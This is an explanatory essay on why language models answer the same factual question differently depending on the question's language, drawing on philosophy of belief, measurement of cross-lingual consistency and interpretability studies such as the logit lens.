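# Belief and knowledge in language models whose answers change with the language of the question: compartmentalized, fragmented and in-between belief

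## What is at issue when a model affirms a fact in one language and denies it in another?

Most large language models learn from text in many languages, and their answer to a question can change with the language it is asked in. Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, asked Meta's 2023 model LLaMA2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada. It answered "Toronto", but the researchers could read the English word "Ottawa" from its internal states partway through the calculation. LLaMA2 would probably answer "Ottawa" in English, where it got 81% of their test questions right, against 54% in Chinese.

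LLaMA2 affirms in English that Ottawa is the capital of Canada but denies it in Chinese, so we can't explain both answers by saying simply that it believes this or that it doesn't.

LLaMA2 is an old model, but it makes a good example because researchers have traced its error through the model. Newer models also give answers that depend on the language. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) gave exam questions from 86 countries to models including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, once in the original language and once in English. Each model got some questions right in only one of the two. Among questions about a particular region that a leading model got right in just one language, 61% to 73% were right only in the original. Some of these cases may come from poor translation, since GPT-5.5 produced the English versions and people did not check them all.

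### How a model arrives at an answer

A prompt is the text a user gives a model. Software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, 32 in the version of LLaMA2 that Wang and colleagues studied. Each layer recalculates every token's list, mixing in information from earlier tokens. The calculation uses the model's weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. After the last layer, the model gives a score to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next, until the answer is complete.

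Each token's score *z* gives it a probability proportional to e^(*z*/*T*), where *T* is a setting called the temperature. Suppose there are only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the leading token has a probability of 73%; at 0.8 this rises to 78%, and at 1.2 it falls to 70%. If the software always picks the leading token, it will normally give the same answer every time. But it is common for software to draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, and then it can answer "Ottawa" on one try and "Toronto" on the next, in the same language and with no change inside the model.

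A model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so a single answer is weak evidence of its tendency. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, asked four models each question ten times at each of two temperatures and counted the answers. The mix of answers shifted with the language. On a measure that is zero when two mixes are identical, the average difference was 0.13 for capitals and 0.41 for people's occupations, where more than one answer may be right. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) also reports significantly more variation from run to run in languages with less training text.

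LLaMA2 uses one set of weights for every language, trained on text in all of them, 89.7% of it English. Wang and colleagues found that a question produces similar internal states in the middle layers whichever language it is asked in, and they describe these layers as a shared concept space. To see what a middle layer contains, they applied the model's final scoring step to it, as if the calculation ended there. This is how they found "Ottawa" partway through a calculation that ended in "Toronto".

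### Three patterns

A model gives divergent answers when its answer to a factual question changes with the language of the question. These answers come in at least three patterns, which differ in how much conflict they involve.

In the mildest case, a model answers correctly in one language and says in another that it does not know. Had LLaMA2 done this in Chinese, it would have failed to affirm that Ottawa is the capital, but it would not have denied it. The evidence for this pattern is rather indirect. *HealMed* (2026) reports that GPT-4o refused none of 400 open-ended medical questions in English and eight of 400 in Zulu, but refusals of medical questions may reflect company policy more than a gap in the model's ability. The newer GPT-5.4 refused only 0.06% of questions across nine languages. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) describes Gemma and Qwen models that wrongly declined solvable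 math problems more often in French and Greek than in English, under a prompt that made them more likely to decline in general.

"Toronto" belongs to a second pattern, in which a model answers correctly in one language and wrongly in another. The language a model reasons in can also affect whether its answer is right. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, give the example of a question that a model gets wrong when it reasons in English and right when it reasons in Japanese. In their tests on general facts, accuracy rose by 7 points when models reasoned in the language of the question, and by 16 points when they chose a language after considering where the fact came from. So a wrong answer does not show that the right one is missing from the weights.

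The conflict is sharpest when a model accepts a statement in one language and rejects its translation in another. In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,500 statements in eight languages, including Portuguese and Turkish. Half the statements were false, such as "Croatia shares border with Bulgaria". They asked for the single word TRUE or FALSE and compared the scores the model gave the two words. When a model judged a statement correctly in English, it misjudged the statement in another language 15.7% of the time on average.

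Some of these reversals reflect a habit of giving the same answer in one language, largely regardless of the statement. Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SWORD*, found that a small Llama 3.1 model accepted 88% of true statements in Korean, compared with 80% in English. But in Korean it mostly answered "true" to false statements as well, accepting about three quarters of those made by swapping in a random subject. Ahmad and colleagues guarded against this by setting the cut-off between TRUE and FALSE separately for each language, so such a habit is less likely to explain their figure. Stronger models may be more consistent across languages. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) gives an example in which switching from English to Welsh leads one model to accept a wrong answer and another to reject a right one, while GPT-6.1 judges both answers correctly in both languages.

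### Why "Toronto" conflicts with "Ottawa"

Accepting a statement in one language and rejecting its translation in another is a direct conflict. Naming a different city as a country's capital in each language is a conflict only if the country has exactly one capital. Canada does, so "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" and "Toronto is the capital of Canada" cannot both be true. South Africa has more than one, so "Pretoria" in one language and "Cape Town" in another would both be fair answers.

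A model's answers in two languages contradict each other only if they cannot both be true and if the difference remains after one has ruled out chance, answering habits and differences of meaning. The choice of test questions therefore matters. Wang and colleagues left out relations that allow several correct answers, such as which country borders a given country. Manev kept some of them, and mentions the nationality of a person with two citizenships. A change of language may also rightly change the answer. Romanou and colleagues put questions about voting ages and speed limits in a separate category because the correct answer depends on the country. If the question names no country, the model has to guess it, perhaps from the language.

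### One proposition, two answers

Philosophers call what a sentence expresses a "proposition". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the standard example of "snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss", which express the same proposition. On the usual view, belief is the attitude of taking a proposition to be true, whether or not one is thinking about it. What someone believes therefore doesn't depend on the words or language used to express it.

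The Canadian case is puzzling because the English and Chinese sentences express the same proposition, so it seems that LLaMA2 should either believe it or not. If belief were an attitude to sentences, the model could accept the English one and reject the Chinese one without conflict. A person who speaks no Chinese would also fail the Chinese question, because they wouldn't understand it. But LLaMA2 replies in Chinese with the name of a large Canadian city, so its failure can't be explained that way.

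The puzzle rests on an assumption about how beliefs explain behaviour. In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, the philosopher Andy Egan describes theories he calls unified models, which use one set of beliefs or one assignment of probabilities to explain everything a subject does at a time, insofar as belief explains it. Frank Ramsey compared belief to a map by which we steer. On a unified model, each subject has a single map, and all of the subject's beliefs are, in Egan's phrase, "always on".

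The version with a set of beliefs predicts that the model will answer "Ottawa" in both languages if the set contains the proposition that Ottawa is the capital, and "Toronto" in both if it contains the proposition about Toronto. If the set contains neither, there is no reason to expect a definite answer in either language.

A single assignment of probabilities explains the answers no better. Let *p* be the model's probability that Ottawa is the capital and *q* its probability that Toronto is. If the model names the city it holds more probable, the English answer requires *p* > *q* and the Chinese answer requires *q* > *p*. We could instead assume that the model names each city as often as its probability suggests. This is generous, since a degree of belief is about the world and a token's probability is about what text comes next. But a single assignment would then predict the same mix of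 answers in both languages. If the model were asked ten times in each language and answered "Ottawa" nine times in English and once in Chinese, the best-fitting single value of *p* would be 0.5. Even with that value, "Ottawa" would come up at least nine times in English and at most once in Chinese in only about one in 8,700 such experiments.

Egan argues that it does not help to let the set contain both propositions despite their inconsistency. He uses an example from David Lewis, who once believed that the railway in Princeton ran north–south, that Nassau Street ran east–west, and that the two were parallel. On Egan's account, someone with these beliefs would point north at a right angle to the street when standing on Nassau Street, and along the tracks when on the train. Such a person would never act as if the town had an impossible geometry. They would follow one consistent picture in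 one place and a different consistent picture in the other, and we could not predict from a single inconsistent set which they would follow where. Likewise, we could not predict from a set containing both of LLaMA2's answers which city it would name in Chinese.

The milder pattern, a right answer in one language and "I don't know" in another, also has a human counterpart in Egan's chapter. Lucille cannot name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but when asked whether the name was Gretl, she immediately says yes. Both questions call for the same piece of information. A high probability for "Gretl" would explain her confident yes but not her earlier failure to name the child, while a low probability would explain only the failure.

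A change of belief between the two questions is a weak defence of the unified model. The weights stay the same, and apart from the random sampling of tokens, only the prompt differs. Being asked something in Chinese is no evidence that the capital of Canada is Toronto. A better defence is that perhaps only one of the answers expresses the model's belief, and the other is a slip, as when a person says "left" and means "right". The "Ottawa" in LLaMA2's middle layers gives this some support, because the error may lie in turning the answer into Chinese. This defence is harder to extend to the verdicts that Ahmad and colleagues collected. They kept the answer words TRUE and FALSE in English throughout, so the models had no answer to translate.

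If the unified model fails, there are three candidates to replace it, which philosophers developed for people whose beliefs do not fit together. On the first, the subject stores beliefs in separate compartments, each of which guides behaviour in some situations and not in others. On the second, the subject has a single body of information, but each situation makes only part of it available. On the third, the subject is in between believing and not believing, so neither description is right. These accounts may not always be rivals. Egan leaves open how far in-between belief differs from a fragmented picture, in which different information guides a subject in different situations.

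The three accounts do not settle whether language models have beliefs at all. The question here is which account best describes a model whose answers change with the language, if talk of belief applies to models. Much depends on what one takes belief to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, representationalists hold that a believer has a stored internal state with the right content, playing the right role. Dispositionalists look to the pattern of what the subject does and would do. In LLaMA2's case, a representationalist would ask what role the "Ottawa" in the middle layers plays, while for a dispositionalist the "Toronto" at the end already counts against the belief.

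## How often do the answers diverge, and when is a divergence a real contradiction?

Published figures for divergence run from about 5% of questions to more than 80%. Much of this spread comes from differences in how researchers count divergence. Comparing a model's accuracy in two languages is not enough to measure it. If a model gets 60% of the questions right in English and 60% in Korean, the questions it gets right in both languages could make up anywhere from 20% to 60% of the total.

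### Measures of agreement

The simplest remedy is to measure overlap, which is the number of questions a model gets right in both languages divided by the number it gets right in at least one. Park and colleagues compare languages this way. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right in English, 50 in Chinese and 45 in both. It gets 85 right in at least one language, so the overlap is 45/85, or 0.53. Even if the 50 questions it got right in Chinese were all among the 80 it got right in English, the overlap would be only 50/80, or 0.63. A low overlap may therefore mainly show that the model is weaker in one of the languages.

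Overlap also doesn't measure whether a model gives the same wrong answer in both languages. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, instead count how often the two answers match, right or wrong. In their example, a model that names Marrakesh as the capital of Morocco in both English and German is wrong but consistent. This measure has a ceiling too, because if a model is 80% accurate in one language and 60% accurate in the other, at least 20% of its answers must differ.

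Jirui Qi, Raquel Fernández and Arianna Bisazza proposed a finer measure in 2023, the ranking-based consistency score, or RankC. It applies when the model has to rank a fixed list of *N* candidate answers. Let *P*(*j*) be the share of the top *j* candidates in one language that are also among the top *j* in the other. The score for a question is

*w*(1)*P*(1) + *w*(2)*P*(2) + … + *w*(*N*)*P*(*N*), where *w*(*j*) = e^(*N*−*j*) / (e^(*N*−1) + e^(*N*−2) + … + e^0).

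RankC is the average of these scores over all questions. The weights add up to 1 and fall quickly, so the top of the list counts most. With three candidates, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Suppose a model ranks Ottawa, Toronto and Montreal in that order in English, and swaps the first two in Chinese. The top candidates differ, so *P*(1) is 0, while *P*(2) and *P*(3) are both 1. The RankC score for the question is 0.33. If the model had swapped Toronto and Montreal instead, the score would be 0.88. RankC doesn't measure accuracy, so a model that puts Toronto first in both languages can get a perfect score. It also doesn't measure how close the candidates are. If Ottawa and Toronto are nearly tied, a tiny shift can swap them and lower the score by two thirds.

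### Current rates

Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, gave 3,300 quiz questions to 30 open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each question had four options and came in English, French, Italian, Spanish, German and Dutch. On average, for 52% of the questions, a model answered correctly in some languages and wrongly in others.

Lucky guesses could account for much of this 52%, because each question has only four options. The models' average accuracy was about 48%. A model that knew just over 30% of the facts in every language and guessed at random on the rest, separately in each language, would also score about 48%. It would have mixed results on 57% of the questions without holding any false beliefs. Real models probably guess less independently, since they may choose the same misleading option in several languages. Still, the 52% figure is compatible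 with very little contradiction.

Mosolova and Seddah also looked for questions that at least ten models got right in English but wrong in three or more of the other languages. They found 181, or 5.5%. Even this count may include questions that aren't real contradictions, because a question would meet the standard about 11% of the time if all 30 models guessed at random.

Luck matters less when the model has to produce the answer itself. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* reports results for two open models on ECLeKTic, a set of 383 questions about facts from Wikipedia pages that exist in only one language. Across twelve languages, GLM-4.5-Air had mixed results on 53% of the questions and a Qwen3 model on 41%. GLM-4.5-Air got only nine questions right in every language, and the Qwen3 model only six. With 150 questions about prehistory in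 42 languages, the rates of mixed results rose to 81% and 83%. Each added language is another chance for an answer to differ, so these percentages mean little without the number of languages tested.

Larger commercial models do better, though a gap remains. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 got 65% of ECLeKTic questions right in the language of the original page and 59% in the other languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 68% and 59%.

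*Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026), the newest comparison of this kind, covers 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash. It finds that accuracy in other languages rises almost linearly with accuracy in the original one, so a model may seem to transfer knowledge between languages better when it has simply learned more. To correct for this, Bajpai and colleagues ask each question ten times in each language and estimate how often a model is right in other languages for a given success rate in the original. The larger of two open OpenAI models got 25.4% right in other languages and the smaller 18.0%, but both scored about 0.82 on the corrected measure. Roughly, if either model always gets a question right in the original language, it gets it right about 82% of the time in other languages.

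Bajpai and colleagues find that differences between languages have clearly shrunk over time, and have nearly disappeared in mathematics and in multiple-choice questions that need reasoning. The exam results for GPT-5.5 and its contemporaries show that differences remain in regional knowledge.

Answers seem to diverge most on rare facts. They diverge little on well-known capitals, and Manev's figures were much lower for capitals than for occupations. In the trivia questions, the 181 cases fell most often under general knowledge, sport, films, people, food and animals, though these are raw counts, which favour large categories. Names are a common cause of divergence. Piratla and colleagues closed 60% to 70% of the gap for Gemini 2.0 models by leaving names in their original form.

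No single ranking of languages holds for every model. Ahmad and colleagues measured the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters reached 0.857 in English but 0.523 in Arabic. A Mistral model was weakest in Portuguese, where it got 0.646 against 0.834 in English. Portuguese isn't rare online, so a shortage of text probably doesn't fully explain the gap. Across all eight models, English led by an average of only 0.046.

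### Chance

Random sampling can make two answers differ even within one language. Piratla and colleagues argue that it accounts for most of the gap between languages.

A change of language could alter a model's answers in two ways. The model may favour the same answer in both languages but be less sure of it in one, in which case the resulting errors are called unbiased. Or it may favour a different answer, in which case the errors are biased. Distinguishing these cases takes a vote over many answers in each language, since one answer from each isn't enough.

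Suppose a model answers "Ottawa" 90% of the time in English and "Toronto" the rest of the time. In Chinese, it answers "Ottawa" 60% of the time in the unbiased case and 40% of the time in the biased case. The table shows how often the winning answers in the two languages agree.

| Answers drawn in each language | "Ottawa" 60% in Chinese | "Ottawa" 40% in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 42% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
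| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Voting brings the languages together if only confidence differs, and drives them apart if the favourite differs.

Their mathematics yields a second prediction. Let *P* be the share of answers that match the favourite in the original language, and *m* the number of possible answers. In the unbiased case, the model's scores in the other language are the same scores multiplied by some factor *γ* between 0 and 1. The favourite's share in that language is then at least

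1 / (1 + (*m* − 1)^(1−*γ*) × ((1 − *P*)/*P*)^*γ*).

With ten possible answers and *γ* = 0.5, a share of 90% in the original language guarantees a share of only 50% in the other. A share of 99% guarantees 77%, and 99.9% guarantees 91%. So if chance explains the gap, the gap should shrink on questions that the model answers with great confidence in the original language.

Both predictions held up. Piratla and colleagues drew ten answers to each question from five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the gap between languages shrank steadily as they averaged over more answers. The gap was close to zero on questions that models answered confidently. They estimate that errors are unbiased for about 90% of ECLeKTic questions, and for about 95% of a multiple-choice set whose options are in a mixture of languages. They found that some of the remaining cases were translation errors.

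This is good evidence that much of the divergence is instability, but the figures of 90% and 95% leave room for a fair number of stable, opposite answers in particular pairs of languages. For ECLeKTic, the researchers compared the average answer in the original language with the average over all eleven other languages, so a firm wrong answer in Hebrew alone could have little effect on the result. For the multiple-choice questions, a change in the model's favourite answer did not count as a full mismatch. If the original favourite fell from 60% to 40% and lost its lead, the change counted as only 0.2 of a mismatch.

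Piratla and colleagues found that removing chance by setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable token, can mislead. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash when the Indian organisation Kreeda Bharti was founded, which was in 1992. At the default setting its answers averaged 1991.7, with a spread of about eight years. At temperature zero the answer was 1986 every time. A repeatable answer can still differ from the model's usual answers, perhaps because a choice early in the response affects everything after it.

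Repeated sampling at an ordinary temperature is the better test. If 17 of 20 Chinese answers are "Toronto", the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of "Toronto" runs from 62% to 97%, and we can call it the model's stable answer in Chinese. If 11 of 20 are "Toronto", the interval runs from 32% to 77%, and we can't say which answer the model gives most often.

The effect of wording also needs to be checked. Ohmer and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 who had won medals in Olympic downhill skiing. Its answers matched 88.9% of the time when they repeated the same English question, and 61.5% of the time when they paraphrased it in English. A model that answers two English wordings differently may well give a different answer in Chinese too, and the language itself may have little to do with it.

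Sampling can't explain the reversals that Ahmad and colleagues found, because they read the verdicts directly from the scores for TRUE and FALSE. But they used one fixed template per language, and a very small change to the prompt may reverse the verdict on a statement whose score is near the cut-off.

### A habit of saying "true"

To detect a habit of accepting nearly everything in one language, one has to test a model on both true and false statements.

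SWORD, the benchmark by Park and colleagues, does so with 500 facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as a subject, a relation and an object. The researchers falsified each fact in four ways, by replacing either the subject or the object with either a random item or a more plausible one from another fact with the same relation. For "Ottawa is the capital of Canada", this might give "Beethoven is the capital of Canada", "Ottawa is the capital of oxygen", "Paris is the capital of Canada" and "Ottawa is the capital of France". Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the true and false versions in eight languages, for a total of 20,000 statements. Five models then judged each one as true or false.

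Llama 3.1 8B was the model that accepted most statements in Korean, whether true or false.

Such acceptance rates depend both on how well a model tells true statements from false ones and on how readily it says "true". Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, measures the two separately. Let *H* be the share of true statements the model accepts and *F* the share of false ones. The function *z* turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. Sensitivity is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), which is zero if the model can't tell the two kinds of statement apart. Bias is *c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]/2, which is negative if the model leans towards "true" and positive if it leans towards "false".

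For Llama in English, *H* is 80.1% and *F*, for statements with a random subject, is 30.5%. This makes *z*(*H*) 0.85 and *z*(*F*) −0.51, so *d′* is 1.36 and *c* is −0.17. The table compares these figures with those for Korean and for a Qwen model with the opposite tendency. The Qwen figures exclude "unsure" answers.

| Model and language | Accepts true statements | Accepts random-subject statements | Sensitivity *d′* | Bias *c* |
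|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, English | 80.1% | 30.5% | 1.36 | −0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Korean | 88.4% | 75.2% | 0.51 | −0.94 |
| Qwen3 14B, English | 71.8% | 14.7% | 1.63 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 14B, Korean | 27.4% | 5.8% | 0.97 | 1.09 |

In Korean, Llama leans heavily towards "true" and Qwen towards "false", and both become worse at telling true statements from false ones. Someone who tested only true statements would conclude that Llama knows more in Korean than in English and that Qwen lacks most of the knowledge it shows in English.

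If Llama kept its Korean sensitivity (how well it tells true statements from false ones) but had its English bias (how readily it accepts statements in general), it would accept about 46% of the false random-subject statements instead of 75%. So of the 45 percentage points that separate Korean from English, about 29 come from the difference in bias and 16 from lower sensitivity in Korean. This estimate assumes that the scores for true and false statements follow normal curves of equal width, as the standard formulas do.

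Suppose that Llama rejects "Toronto is the capital of Canada" in English and accepts it in Korean. Its "true" is very weak evidence that it holds this belief in Korean. In Korean, the model is only 1.2 times as likely to say "true" to a true statement as to one with a random subject, compared with 2.6 times in English. It would probably have accepted the statement about Beethoven as well.

The loss of sensitivity also doesn't show that the model believes the falsehood, because a model that can't tell true from false in Korean is closer to having no view than to having the opposite one. If it generally believed falsehoods in Korean, it would accept them more often than truths, and *d′* would be negative. Similarly, the small Llama model's score of 0.523 in Arabic is close to chance, whereas a score well below 0.5 would suggest that it systematically takes false statements for true ones.

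An average can still hide individual facts on which a model really does contradict itself across languages. To find them, we can compare how strongly the model leans towards "true" for "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" and for "Toronto is the capital of Canada", first in English and then in Korean. A general tendency to answer "true" raises both scores, so it should largely cancel out in the comparison. If the model favoured Ottawa in English but Toronto in Korean, that would be much better evidence of a contradiction than a single "true".

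SWORD has its own weaknesses. Park and colleagues treat a statement as false if Wikidata does not contain it, but Wikidata may be incomplete. Llama 3.1 does not officially support Korean. Bad translation is less of a worry with Korean and English, because members of the team know both well. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no comparable collapse in Korean, but it had written the sentences it judged, which may have given it an advantage.

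### Differences of meaning and faulty translation

Two sentences may be good translations of each other and still not express the same proposition. *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) examines a case from philosophy, the phrase "knows how to".

They start from an earlier survey by Mizumoto of English and Japanese speakers. One story describes someone who has never skied but has learned about it from textbooks and videos. 19% of the English speakers said that this person knows how to ski, while 68% of the Japanese speakers did. In another story, someone gains the ability to sing well by artificial means, without training. 79% of the English speakers said that this person knows how to sing well, while 17% of the Japanese speakers did.

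The two differences run in opposite directions, so a general tendency to say yes in one language can't explain them. Mizumoto and colleagues conclude that the expressions differ in meaning. Roughly, the English phrase is more about being able to do something, and the Japanese one is more about knowing how one ought to do it. If they are right, an English "no" and a Japanese "yes" about the skier can both be true.

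In 2024 they gave these stories to four chatbots, at least five times in each language. For the skier, all four always answered no in English. In Japanese, ChatGPT and Claude 3 still answered no, Microsoft's Copilot always answered yes, and Gemini answered yes in five of ten attempts. For the singer, Copilot always answered yes in English and no in Japanese. ChatGPT and Claude answered no in both languages. Gemini answered no in English and yes in Japanese, the reverse of what most people say.

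Copilot's answers may diverge without contradicting each other. They were stable and opposite, and they went in both directions, so the tests would rule out chance and a habit of saying "true". But the answers match what most speakers of each language say, so Copilot may have picked up two different meanings. It was not consistent about this, though. It said no in Japanese to a similar story about swimming, and when the researchers pointed out that its answers differed between languages, it conceded that they were inconsistent. Gemini's answers about the singer are harder to explain by a difference in meaning.

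Mizumoto and colleagues hold that two sentences can be correct translations of each other even when one is true and the other false. If so, at least in such cases, the sentences express different propositions, and accepting one while rejecting the other is not a contradiction. Researchers can check whether a pair of sentences differs in this way by asking speakers of both languages about the same clear cases. There is little reason to expect a difference for "capital of Canada", but words such as "knows", "intentional" or "friend" would need more careful checking.

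Ordinary translation errors are easier to find. When Piratla and colleagues examined some divergences that survived voting, they found that the name of a festival, "Rock Basement", had become "Rock Cellar" in Chinese. Restoring the original name removed the error. In a Japanese question about an inscription, "issued" had become "published". Grading can also introduce errors, and the language model they used to mark the answers made slightly more mistakes outside English. To check their results, they repeated the analysis on questions whose answer is a year, which simple software can mark.

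Ohmer and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a question in English, asked it to translate the question into German, Italian, Dutch or Swedish, and then asked it the translated question in a new request. Because the model produced the translation itself, it is hard to attribute a different answer to someone else's translation having changed the meaning.

They tried this on simple facts, such as writers' birth years and the cities where companies have their headquarters. The model translated only the sentence pattern, and the researchers inserted the names, so they could check every translation by hand. In every comparison they report, consistency was below the ceiling set by the model's accuracy. GPT-3.5 is now very old, so these results are weak evidence of how often current models are inconsistent, but the method works with any model that can translate well.

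Self-translation does not rule out every difference of meaning. In the ski and karaoke cases, the chatbots produced their own translations, which the researchers corrected where needed, and "knows how to" survived translation into Japanese and back. But a model can treat two expressions as translations of each other even though speakers apply them differently.

### A checklist

None of these studies applies all the tests together, so nobody can yet say how common real contradictions are. A difference in meaning is unlikely to explain LLaMA2's answer of "Toronto", since the question is simple and Canada has one capital. But one answer doesn't show that the model would keep naming Toronto if the question were repeated or reworded.

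A divergence counts as a contradiction if it passes these tests:

1. **The answers exclude each other.** The question has only one right answer, which does not change with the place or date that the language suggests. "Ottawa" and its Chinese name count as the same answer.
2. **The translation is sound.** Someone who knows both languages has checked it, and the divergence remains when the model translates the question itself.
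3. **The key words mean the same.** Speakers of both languages apply them alike in clear cases.
4. **Each answer is stable.** Over 20 or more attempts at an ordinary temperature, one answer clearly leads in each language, and the leading answers differ.
5. **The difference follows the language.** Several wordings within each language give the same leading answer.
6. **No answering habit explains it.** In a true-or-false test, the model leans more towards "true" for the fact than for a false alternative in one language, and the other way round in the other.

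## What happens inside the model when the answers diverge?

When a model answers the same question differently in two languages, the answers alone don't show where the difference arises. With open-weight models, researchers can trace how the model processes a question from layer to layer and alter the computation partway. They can also teach a model an invented fact in one language and test whether it can use that fact in another. These experiments help show whether the right answer is present inside a model when it gives a wrong one, and whether the model stores one copy of a fact or several.

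### Reading a middle layer

The main tool is the logit lens, which Wang and colleagues used to find "Ottawa" in LLaMA2's middle layers. A logit is the score a model gives a token. The model computes these scores by multiplying *h*, the list of numbers that its last layer produces at the end of the prompt, by a fixed matrix *U* with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies *U* to the list from an earlier layer instead, which gives a ranking of all tokens at that layer. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare it to a print statement, a line of code that displays a program's intermediate results.

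The lens can miss information in earlier layers, because training fits *U* to the last layer and earlier ones may hold information in a form that *U* can't decode. Lu and colleagues consider the method's reliability in early layers questionable. Finding the right answer at the top of a middle layer's ranking is fairly good evidence that the model has retrieved it, while not finding it in the ranking is weaker evidence that the model hasn't. The lens also shows only the next token, which may be just the start of an answer. For the model BLOOM, for example, the Chinese names of South America and Antarctica start with the same token.

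An answer that researchers can read from a middle layer may have no influence on the final answer. To find out whether it has any, they have to intervene in the model's calculation.

### From the question to the answer

Wang and colleagues collected 2,619 facts of 20 kinds, such as capitals, continents and religions, in 17 languages. They studied the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 model in 12 of these languages and a 560-million-parameter version of BLOOM in seven. BLOOM's training text is more balanced across languages than LLaMA2's, with 31.3% of it in English.

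They used the lens to track the right answer in English and in the language of the question. They also measured how similar the internal states were for pairs of questions in different languages. The two questions in a pair were about the same fact, the same relation with different answers (the capital of Canada and the capital of Spain), or facts with nothing in common (the capital of Canada and the official language of Spain).

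In LLaMA2's first layers, the prompts within all three kinds of pair look alike, partly because every prompt ends with the words "The answer is:". Around layer 9, the unrelated pairs become less similar, which suggests that the model is processing the relation. From layer 12, the Canada and Spain questions also become less similar, as the model starts to work out the particular answer. Pairs that ask for the same fact stay similar until about layer 28, when the model turns the answer into the language of the question. Consistent with this, the right answer rises in the rankings in both languages from layer 12, and after layer 28 the English version falls while the other keeps rising.

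| Stage | LLaMA2 | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
| The model processes the relation | from about layer 9 | from about layer 9 |
| The right answer rises in the shared concept space | layers 12 to 28 | layers 15 to 19 |
| The model converts the answer into the language of the question | from layer 28 | from layer 19 |

When the question is in Chinese, the lens finds mostly English tokens in LLaMA2's middle and upper layers. In BLOOM it finds tokens from several languages, mainly those written in Latin script. So the shared concept space need not be English, and even in LLaMA2 an English word may only be the nearest label for a state that belongs to no particular language.

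To study errors, Wang and colleagues looked at facts that a model gets right in English and wrong in another language. On average, the right answer still rises in the middle layers, but a wrong one overtakes it in the last few. This happens, for example, when LLaMA2 is asked in Chinese for the capital of West Germany. They conclude that the model often has the right answer but loses it while converting it into the other language.

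*When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) concludes that models mostly process information in the language of the input rather than in a shared space, which makes it harder to reach what they learned in another language. Earlier work had mainly looked at whether knowledge learned in English reaches other languages, while this study tested the opposite direction. Its conclusion may be compatible with the evidence for a shared space if a model trained mostly on English is better at using English facts to answer Chinese questions than at using Chinese facts to answer English ones.

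### Recall failure and conversion failure

Lu and colleagues counted how often the right answer is lost at each stage. They wrote 477 facts in each of six languages (English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish), 2,862 items in all. The facts were of ten kinds, including currencies, religions and the instruments musicians play. The researchers had Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, complete sentences such as "The main religion in Thailand is".

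It got 21.3% of the items right. In these cases the English answer typically began to rise around layer 10 and led the ranking by layer 21, before the answer in the language of the question took over in the last layers. The errors were of two kinds:

- **Conversion failure.** In 21.7% of the errors, the right English answer came to the fore around layer 21, but the model did not put it into the language of the question.
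- **Recall failure.** In the other 78.3%, the right answer never came to the fore.

Out of 1,000 items, the model got about 213 right, lost about 171 in conversion and failed to recall about 616. Wang and colleagues put more emphasis on conversion, perhaps because they looked only at facts the model gets right in English. Lu and colleagues counted all errors, and some of these probably involve facts the model lacks in every language. The two studies also used different models and languages, so we can't infer from either result how common each failure is in general.

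LLaMA2's answer "Toronto" is a conversion failure, because "Ottawa" appeared in the model's intermediate layers. If it hadn't, we could not have told from the logit lens alone whether the model lacked the fact or had failed to retrieve it.

### Repairs that add no facts

If a model loses an answer it already has, researchers should be able to repair the error without supplying the answer. Wang and colleagues did this by replacing LLaMA2's last layers with a much simpler calculation. For each language, they fitted a matrix *W* and a list of numbers *b* so that *Wh* + *b*, where *h* is the state at layer 30, approximates the state at the last layer. They used 25 examples of each relation, all of which the model already answered correctly. With this shortcut, LLaMA2 answers the Chinese question about Canada with the Chinese word for "Ottawa".

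The shortcut raised average accuracy from 71.47% to 76.08% for LLaMA2 and from 43.24% to 51.67% for BLOOM. The gain can't come from the examples used for fitting, because the models already had those right. It was modest, a net reduction in errors of about 16% for LLaMA2 and 15% for BLOOM. Translating the questions into English with Google Translate and the answers back was much less accurate than using the unmodified models, at 53.88% for LLaMA2 and 28.03% for BLOOM.

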